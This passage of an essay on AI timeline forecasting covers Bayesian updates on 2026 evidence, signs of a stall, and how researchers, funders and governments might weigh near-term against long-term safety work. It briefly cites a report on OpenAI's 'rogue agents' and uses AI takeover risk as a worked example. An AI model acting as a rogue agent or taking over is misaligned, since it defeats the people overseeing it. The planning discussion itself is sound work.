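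She settles on a likelihood of 0.8 for early success, because it should have produced rapid progress across the board by now. She gives slower success 0.6. She gives a stall 0.2, since one could still begin in 2028, but she would have expected the messier measures to lag further behind by now. (These likelihoods are invented too.) Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives 0.32, 0.15 and 0.07. Dividing each result by their total, 0.54, makes the probabilities add up to one again.

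| Outcome | Before | Chance of the 2026 evidence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early success | 40% | 0.8 | 59% |
| Slower success | 25% | 0.6 | 28% |
| Stall | 35% | 0.2 | 13% |

As before, she gives transformative AI an 80 percent chance in 2031–2040 after slower success and a 20 percent chance after a stall.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by the end of 2030 | 40% | 59% |
| Arrival in 2031–2040 | 27% | 25% |
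| Arrival in 2031–2040, if not by 2030 | 45% | 61% |

Her probability for the 2030s has dropped slightly because she now assigns more to the years before. But if 2030 passes without transformative AI, she will be much more optimistic about the following decade than she would have been a year ago. The good news tripled the odds of slower success relative to a stall, and that increase still applies if early success doesn't happen. People who shorten their timelines after a good year often move probability into the next few years but forget to become more optimistic about the decade after 2030 if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then.

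The 61 percent depends only on the other two likelihoods. The 0.8 does not affect it, because missing 2030 rules out early success whatever its probability was. Suppose she had looked only at the speed-up at Anthropic, and thought it four times as likely under early success as under either of the other outcomes. With likelihoods of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the probability of early success would rise to 73 percent, but her probability for the 2030s after a miss would stay at 45 percent. Evidence of very fast research feedback mostly affects the forecast for the next few years, while a rising score on freelance projects also affects the forecast for the 2030s.

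People will disagree most about how likely this progress would be in a stall. Someone who agrees with Naam might say that most of it was on checkable tasks and would have happened even in a stall, and choose 0.5 instead of 0.2. The probability of a stall then falls only from 35 percent to 27 percent, and the chance of transformative AI in the 2030s after a miss rises only from 45 percent to 48 percent.

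She should also avoid updating separately on each impressive number. Time horizons, revenue, the Remote Labor Index and the general capability scores all improved partly because the same few models got better. If she treated them as four independent results and applied 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 to each, her probability of a stall would fall to 0.3 percent, which this evidence does not justify. It is safer to judge the whole set at once, as the example does.

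### Results that would show a stall

The forecaster now needs stronger evidence of a stall to lower her forecast for the 2030s after a miss to her unconditional forecast for that decade. Before the update, evidence 5.4 times as likely in a stall as in slower success would have been enough. Now it would have to be about 25 times as likely, which a single bad year for AI probably wouldn't be.

A bad year on one measure would not amount to a stall. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models with much more compute than GPT-4, without any very large jump in ability. He had thought that 50 percent time horizons might have reached eight hours by then. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than before, and within about a year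 the best models had passed 16 hours. The lack of a very large jump was evidence against extremely fast progress, but calling it a stall would have been a mistake.

Doubling times are a better guide, as long as the forecaster compares them with growth in compute. The rule from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives the following ranges if research feedback adds nothing. The lower end of each range starts from the recent doubling time of four months, and the upper end starts from the older one of seven months.

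| Growth in compute | Expected doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 4–7 months |
| Twofold a year | 8–14 months |
| 1.5-fold a year | 14–24 months |

*METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that growth would return to a slower pace that year or the next, as the one-off shift of compute into reinforcement learning ended, so a return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027 would mean little. A two-year doubling time would be a very bad sign for scaling if compute were still growing fourfold, but only slightly disappointing in the mid-2030s, with compute growing 1.5-fold.

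A stall might affect only messy work, so the most useful measures are those on which AI still does badly. The thresholds below are judgement calls and assume that compute keeps growing about threefold a year through 2028. By the same rule, that growth should double time horizons every five to nine months.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Suggests a stall if, at the end of 2028, it is |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41% | Still under 50% |
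| METR's 80% time horizon | About 3 hours | Under 8 hours |
| Naam's 80% horizon for internal tasks at OpenAI | 16 minutes | Under 1 hour |
| AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful | None | Still none |

All four together would be strong evidence, especially if scores in mathematics and coding had kept rising. That combination is Todd's long scenario. One of them alone might have an ordinary explanation, such as a change in how OpenAI's staff use AI.

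Todd points out that whenever one source of progress has faded, another has taken over, as reinforcement learning did when pretraining slowed in 2024. He says a new source has appeared every one or two years. If companies searched hard for three or four years without finding one, that would suggest researchers had run out of good ideas within the current approach. Free models catching up with the leading paid models would be another warning sign, because catching up is easier when the leaders stop improving.

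OpenAI has also begun to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time, and thezvi reports that OpenAI has asked other companies to do the same. If perplexity stopped falling despite much larger training runs, pretraining itself would have failed, but if it kept falling while the models got no more useful, the problem would be outside pretraining.

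Benchmark scores can flatten even while AI keeps improving. Scores level off near the top of a test because there is little left to gain, and METR is already struggling to make tasks long enough for the best models. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. A small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse, so a flattening curve alone can't show that AI progress is stalling. Time horizons and revenue have less of this problem because hours and dollars have meaning outside the test.

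Public releases can also understate progress. The speed-up at Anthropic came from unreleased models, three of which it finished training between July and October. If companies hold back their best models for safety or to keep an advantage, outsiders could see no progress in a year when the companies made plenty.

The first big disappointment may come at the end of 2027, if no Superhuman AI Researcher has appeared. Many people will then say that scaling has failed. Suppose the forecaster gives this disappointment a 50 percent chance under early success and considers it practically certain under slower success or a stall. Her probability of early success then falls from 59 percent to 42, and her probability for 2031–2040 rises from 25 percent to 35. But her probability for that decade if 2030 also passes without transformative AI is still 61 percent, because the disappointment was equally likely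 under slower success and a stall.

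## Dividing effort between near-term and long-term work

People need more than a forecast to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. Suppose transformative AI is as likely to arrive in 2029 as in the whole of the 2040s. Preparing for 2029 might do more good because few people are ready for it, or less good because two years isn't long enough to achieve much.

### A rule for comparing projects

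To value a project, take each period in which transformative AI might arrive, multiply three factors, and add up the results:

chance of arrival in that period × benefit if it arrives then × share of the work finished in time

The first two factors come from Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The second is leverage, the note's term for how much an extra unit of work would improve the outcome if AI arrived in that period. The third factor is 1 for a project that finishes before the period begins, and 0 for an unfinished project that nobody can use.

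A falling hazard rate greatly affects whether long projects finish in time. The table compares prior B, the long-tailed prior from the compute example, with a constant hazard rate of 12 percent a year. Both give transformative AI a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

| Chance that the project finishes first | Prior B | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, begun in 2027 | 75% | 77% |
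| Four years, begun in 2027 | 60% | 60% |
| Eight years, begun in 2027 | 54% | 36% |
| Ten years, begun in 2031 after a miss | 77% | 28% |

Under prior B, effective compute grows by 5.2 orders of magnitude over the eight years, most of it in the first four, which gives 6 ÷ (6 + 5.2), or 54 percent. Doubling a project's length from four years to eight therefore lowers the figure by only 6 percentage points, compared with 24 under the constant rate.

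The same forecast makes near-term work more urgent. Suppose a team could spend one year testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the results would stay useful for three years. If the team does this in 2027, the chance that transformative AI arrives while the results are useful is 26 percent under prior B. If it waits until 2031, the chance as seen from 2027 is 5 percent, so the work is worth more than five times as much in 2027. Under the constant rate, the two figures are 28 and 17 percent.

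So a forecaster who expects the hazard rate to fall has reason both to hurry with urgent work and to start long projects. But the 54 percent includes every future in which transformative AI arrives long after the project ends, and by then the work may be obsolete or somebody else may have done it. If the benefits of the eight-year project run out at the end of 2050, it helps only if transformative AI arrives in 2035–2050. The chance of that is 16 percent under Prior B and 31 percent under the constant rate.

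The next table applies the whole rule. It assumes that the eight-year project would do twice as much good as the testing project, if it finishes and the AI arrives while it is still useful. (The factor of two is invented.)

| Value of the project | Prior B | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| One year of testing in 2027 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Eight-year project, useful until 2050 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Eight-year project, useful indefinitely | 1.07 | 0.72 |

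A falling hazard rate favours long projects only if their benefits last. A new research field that keeps training people might meet that condition, but an eight-year study of how to regulate the AI companies of 2027 probably wouldn't.

### Ord's case for a mixed portfolio

In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that people should divide their work between early and late arrival dates. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. But he suspects some people who already work on AI safety have gone past hedging against an early arrival and are betting on one, though he admits it's hard to know everything they are working on.

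The projects he thinks this community undervalues take five years or more. They include founding research fields and organisations, building movements, writing books, completing PhDs and rising through large institutions. Some of these grow once they have started. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field that he called AI governance. It now has hundreds of practitioners. (These are successes, of course, and most attempts to found a field or a movement presumably achieve much less.)

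Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. Under prior B, a book begun in 2027 would keep only 58 percent. To be worth choosing over the best quick alternative, the book has to be 1.25 times as valuable at 80 percent and 1.7 times as valuable at 58 percent. The difference matters less than it seems to because, as Ord points out, a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

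Long-term plans also have to work in a world that has changed. By 2035, the United States will be two presidential terms past the current one, other AI companies may be in the lead, and China may have built its own advanced chip industry. Ord therefore recommends being more open to ideas that wouldn't work today and less willing to compromise one's values to please the current leaders of AI companies and governments.

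He also warns that if many years pass without transformative AI, the public may treat the people who warned about it as discredited. He expects some of this in 2027, because many media outlets reported the AI 2027 scenario as a firm prediction. This risk is a reason for forecasters to be careful about what they say now. A forecaster with prior B who tells a minister that transformative AI will arrive by 2030 has, by her own estimate, a 60 percent chance of being wrong. If she instead says the chance is 40 percent and explains what she would recommend if it doesn't arrive by then, the minister is more likely to listen to her in 2031.

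*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues that distant threats are hard to judge, which matters when choosing which projects to start early. Someone who spends a decade on one danger may find that it was the wrong danger, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Work that corrects a group's direction, improves its members' skills or brings in more people is better done early because its benefits accumulate. Early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. Research that has to go through many stages in order may also need an early start, since adding people at the end can't replace the missing years.

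Ord was writing in 2014, when surveyed experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. With a 40 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, much of the specific technical work needs to be done now. But after a clear stall in 2030, the forecaster would be in a position rather like Ord's, and his advice to build up skills, people and money first would apply again.

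### Why some people would still focus on the next few years

Greenblatt replied to *Broad Timelines* that he agreed with its apparent thesis, but that most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance of full automation of AI research and development at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. On those odds, a book that takes five years to write would have to be twice as valuable as the best quick alternative. On Ord's odds, it would have to be 1.25 times as valuable, so the difference in their forecasts explains only part of the disagreement.

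Greenblatt's other reasons are about leverage. He argues that work aimed at an early arrival of transformative AI is more neglected, and easier to target because less will have changed by then. He also thinks an early arrival would be riskier, so good work could reduce risk more. He suspects that people think better about concrete, near-term problems. Finally, he expects work aimed at an early arrival to stay useful if AI comes late, but work aimed at a late arrival to be less useful if AI comes early.

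His point about risk is strong. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 40 percent if transformative AI arrives soon and 10 percent if it arrives late, and a research team can remove a tenth of the risk in either case. The team would prevent 4 percentage points of risk if transformative AI arrives soon and 1 if it arrives late.

Greenblatt's claim that near-term work carries over is harder to accept. If a new paradigm replaces language models, methods for monitoring language models may be of little use. Some near-term measures could even do harm later. Ord gives the example of US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. These may slow China down for a few years, but they could also force it to develop its own chips and so help it get ahead by 2035. Greenblatt says people working on short timelines should think about such downsides, but he thinks they usually aren't a big deal.

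Greenblatt does support some work that takes time to pay off. In a separate comment, he wrote that people concerned with the long-run future were investing too little in recruiting and training others like themselves.

Forethought agrees with him about experienced researchers who can start work at once, but not about funders. It argues that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good, so one has to compare the futures as well as the risks. For fully automated AI research in 2035, one of its two authors gives an 80 percent chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power and, after that, a 96 percent chance of avoiding other catastrophes. The same author then gives a 65 percent chance that good enough values prevail and a 55 percent chance that society avoids serious mistakes in developing and combining them. Multiplying the four gives 0.27, compared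 with 0.21 for 2027. Most of the difference comes from the greater risk of hasty decisions and concentrated power in 2027.

One author estimates that preventing one percentage point of takeover risk is worth about 1.3 times as much in 2035 as in 2027, and the other estimates about 1.5 times as much. Both think the value falls again by 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. They have little confidence in these figures and say a different date could easily have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day.

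In the example above, a factor of 1.5 would raise the team's 1 point in the later case to 1.5, still well short of 4. So Forethought's argument works for funders mainly because they could put more money to good use if AI arrives later. If AI arrives in 2027, experienced people will be scarcer than money, and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. By 2035, funders could have trained more people, and might even be able to hire thousands of AI researchers.

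Forethought separately considers work to improve the future if AI doesn't take over, such as preventing AI-assisted coups. This work helps only if humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, which Forethought thinks is more likely the later it arrives. It therefore tentatively recommends aiming this work at arrival dates around 2045. Greenblatt calls a version of this argument the objection he is most sympathetic to.

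Forethought deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. Under prior B, transformative AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 14 percent chance of arriving in 2031–2040, so work aimed at the 2030s needs about 2.9 times the leverage to be equally valuable today. Under Ord's forecast, arrival is more likely in the 2030s than in the next few years, so work aimed at the 2030s doesn't need greater leverage. The choice of forecast may matter more than any of the arguments about leverage.

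### Whether unfinished research is wasted

Benson-Tilsen makes the opposite complaint to Greenblatt's. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he says people trying to reduce existential risk put too much weight on plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. This follows fairly directly from his long timelines. Someone who accepted prior B could agree that long-term plans are neglected, but would have to show that the field favors short-term plans more than her own odds justify. Neither Benson-Tilsen nor Ord gives figures for how people in the field divide their time.

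In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that long-term research can be worth doing even if timelines are short, because future AI researchers could finish what humans have started. With a half-developed theory, people could give those AIs something specific to work on instead of relying more on the AIs' judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to decision theory and to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. Human researchers might need decades to make either practical.

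In the comments, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to choose to continue the research. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a theory, their AI researchers will probably never work on it. He concluded that people doing long-term research should spend more effort making it credible, and should postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. John Wentworth disagreed that the leaders matter so much, because outsiders can use models that are nearly as good as the best ones. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies automating their own research would keep most of the compute. Unreleased models were behind Anthropic's recent speed-up, which suggests that outsiders may also have to wait for the best models.

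Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines make long-term research perhaps ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time away from work on existing systems, the theory may point in the wrong direction, and researchers have an obvious motive to believe their work still matters.

The rule for comparing projects can include this disagreement by valuing unfinished work at a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the finished project's value. Under prior B, the eight-year project with lasting benefits has a 54 percent chance of finishing. Its expected value rises from 54 percent of the full amount to 58 percent if an interrupted project keeps a tenth of its value, and to 77 percent if it keeps half. Nesov's argument therefore makes a large difference only if AI can pick up the work without much loss. It also requires that people can trust the AIs that continue the work, which is a lot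 to assume when the unfinished work is about how to make AI trustworthy.

### Whether safety funding would shrink in a stall

Long projects look best after a stall, but money for them may be hardest to find then. Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who became rich through technology shares. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, mostly from a Facebook fortune. The next wave of donations will come largely from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. TNW warns that if those shares fell, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink too.

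KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring.

If a stall cut the price by 70 percent before the founders had sold anything, their pledge would still be worth about $34 billion, nearly five times what Coefficient Giving has directed in twelve years. Only part of that would go to AI safety, and the founders might give it away slowly. So a stall would probably leave safety groups with much less than they now hope for, though not necessarily less than they have today. Groups that hire in 2027 and 2028 in expectation of this money would be most at risk.

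*AI stocks could crash* (Todd, 2024) describes other ways a crash would do harm. The public might see people who had warned about AI as alarmists who fell for a bubble. New laws would become harder to pass, projects would close, and morale would suffer. These harms could occur without a stall in AI progress, because share prices can halve while the technology keeps improving. At the time, option prices implied roughly a 15 percent chance that Nvidia's shares would fall by more than half within a year.

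One consolation, Todd says, is that timelines would be lengthening, so the money would be needed less urgently. Some donors deliberately hold AI shares for this reason, a strategy called mission hedging. They will have more to spend if AI advances quickly and less if it doesn't.

Mission hedging makes sense for urgent work but is badly suited to long projects. Suppose a foundation has 80 percent of its money in AI shares and spends 5 percent of its money each year. If those shares lose 70 percent of their value, the foundation is left with 44 percent of what it had. To keep paying for the same projects, it would have to spend more than 11 percent of its remaining money a year. It could avoid this by keeping the money for long projects in other investments, ideally ones that don't fall whenever technology shares do.

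### Writing a staged plan

A staged plan sets out what to do now, when to review it, what evidence would change it and which options to keep open until then. People should write down this evidence in advance because failed predictions are easy to explain away. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* gives the example of Elon Musk, who has predicted almost every year since around 2018 that Tesla's cars were about a year from driving themselves. The essay warns that after a crash, some people may say that AI was on the path they expected until safety measures slowed it down. That could be true, and in that case the slowdown would be an interruption. A plan written in 2026 can include the evidence that would distinguish an interruption from a stall.

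"If progress disappoints" is too vague to use as a trigger. The thresholds given earlier for the end of 2028, such as a Remote Labor Index score still under 50 percent, are specific enough. The whole plan should change only if AI falls short of several of them.

The plan also needs triggers for spending faster if AI progress exceeds expectations. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much funders gain by adjusting their spending when their timelines change. A funder who had been nearly certain of medium timelines and switched to short ones did 40 percent better than one who kept the old spending schedule. Switching from short to medium timelines improved results by only 20 percent. These figures depend on Cook's guesses about the inputs, but they suggest that speeding up spending should take less evidence than slowing it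 down.

If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2030, that alone isn't enough reason to switch to long projects. In the earlier worked example, a ten-year project begun in 2031 would have only a 20 percent chance of finishing in time if scaling still worked, but an 80 percent chance if scaling had stalled. If a war or a pause caused the delay, most of the old plan may still be right, with later dates.

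#### A researcher

A graduate might be choosing between joining a team that tests today's models and starting a five-year PhD on the theory of how AI systems acquire goals. Under prior B, she has a 58 percent chance of finishing the PhD before transformative AI arrives if she starts in 2027. If she tests models for two years first, that chance falls by only 3 percentage points, to 55 percent, and she does urgent work in the two years when it is most likely to matter. Under the constant rate, the same delay would lower her chance by 12 points.

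So she might join the testing team now and review the decision at the end of 2028. If several signs of a stall have appeared, she starts the PhD. If AI is doing much of the research at leading companies by then, she stays, since people who can supervise that work will be in demand. To keep the PhD possible, she stays in touch with a potential supervisor and writes up her theoretical ideas as she has them. If Nesov is right, AI systems could also use these write-ups to continue her research.

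The calculation is different for projects that grow. If she could found a research field whose membership rises 25 percent a year, waiting two years would leave it 36 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, until growth levelled off. An unusually good opportunity that won't come again is also a reason to start the long project now.

#### A funder

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled how fast funders should spend their capital. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5 percent of it each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. Funders were spending at most 3 percent at the time.

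Ignoring investment returns, a funder who spends 5 percent of her remaining money each year from 2027 to 2030, the low end of that range, has 81 percent left for the rest of the 2030s. At 35 percent a year, the high end, she has 18 percent left. Under prior B, there's a 60 percent chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by the end of 2030, so the higher rate makes sense only if she expects other donors to replace her or has very good uses for the money now.

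She might start at 15 percent, which would leave about half. She would spend mostly on people who can do useful work immediately. For a few long projects, she could set aside the full cost at the start and keep it out of AI shares, so that a crash in 2029 wouldn't end an eight-year project halfway through. She would review the plan every year. Strong evidence of research feedback would be a reason to spend faster, provided that good projects could absorb the money. After a stall, she would spend more slowly and put a larger share into new fields and training, which would benefit if salaries and chip prices fell after a crash.

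A funder who holds back money can use it later to pay for AI systems to do research, as Forethought suggests. But she shouldn't save everything for this, because it would help little if the AI can't be trusted, or if it becomes useful only a few weeks before the period when decisions matter most.

#### A government

Ord describes two mistakes officials make when experts disagree about dates. One is to choose the most convenient credible date, like a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to be resolved, which may not happen until it's too late to do more than react.

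A government could begin with measures that take a year or two, such as requiring AI companies to report their compute and the abilities of unreleased models, deciding who would be in charge in an emergency, and hiring people who understand the technology. At the same time, it could start slower work, such as training officials and negotiating ways for countries to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. In a 2014 essay, Ord favours general-purpose resources for early work of this kind, because they stay useful even if the threat differs from what people expected.

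The government would use the reports as evidence in its reviews. If they showed AI taking over most of the research at a leading company, the emergency plan would take effect. If they showed a stall, the government could cut emergency spending but should keep the reporting rules and the trained staff, which would take years to rebuild. It should then also consider funding safety research itself, since tax revenue depends less on AI share prices than private donations do.

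Policies that help if transformative AI arrives early but hurt if it arrives later need an expiry date or a compulsory review. Suppose that restricting chip sales does one unit of good if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, and one unit of harm if it arrives in 2031–2040. Under prior B, the policy has an expected value of 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26 today, so the government should adopt it. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, the policy can no longer do good, and the chance that it does harm rises to 23 percent. Some of that harm will already be unavoidable if China has built its own chip industry by then, so the first review should come well before 2030.
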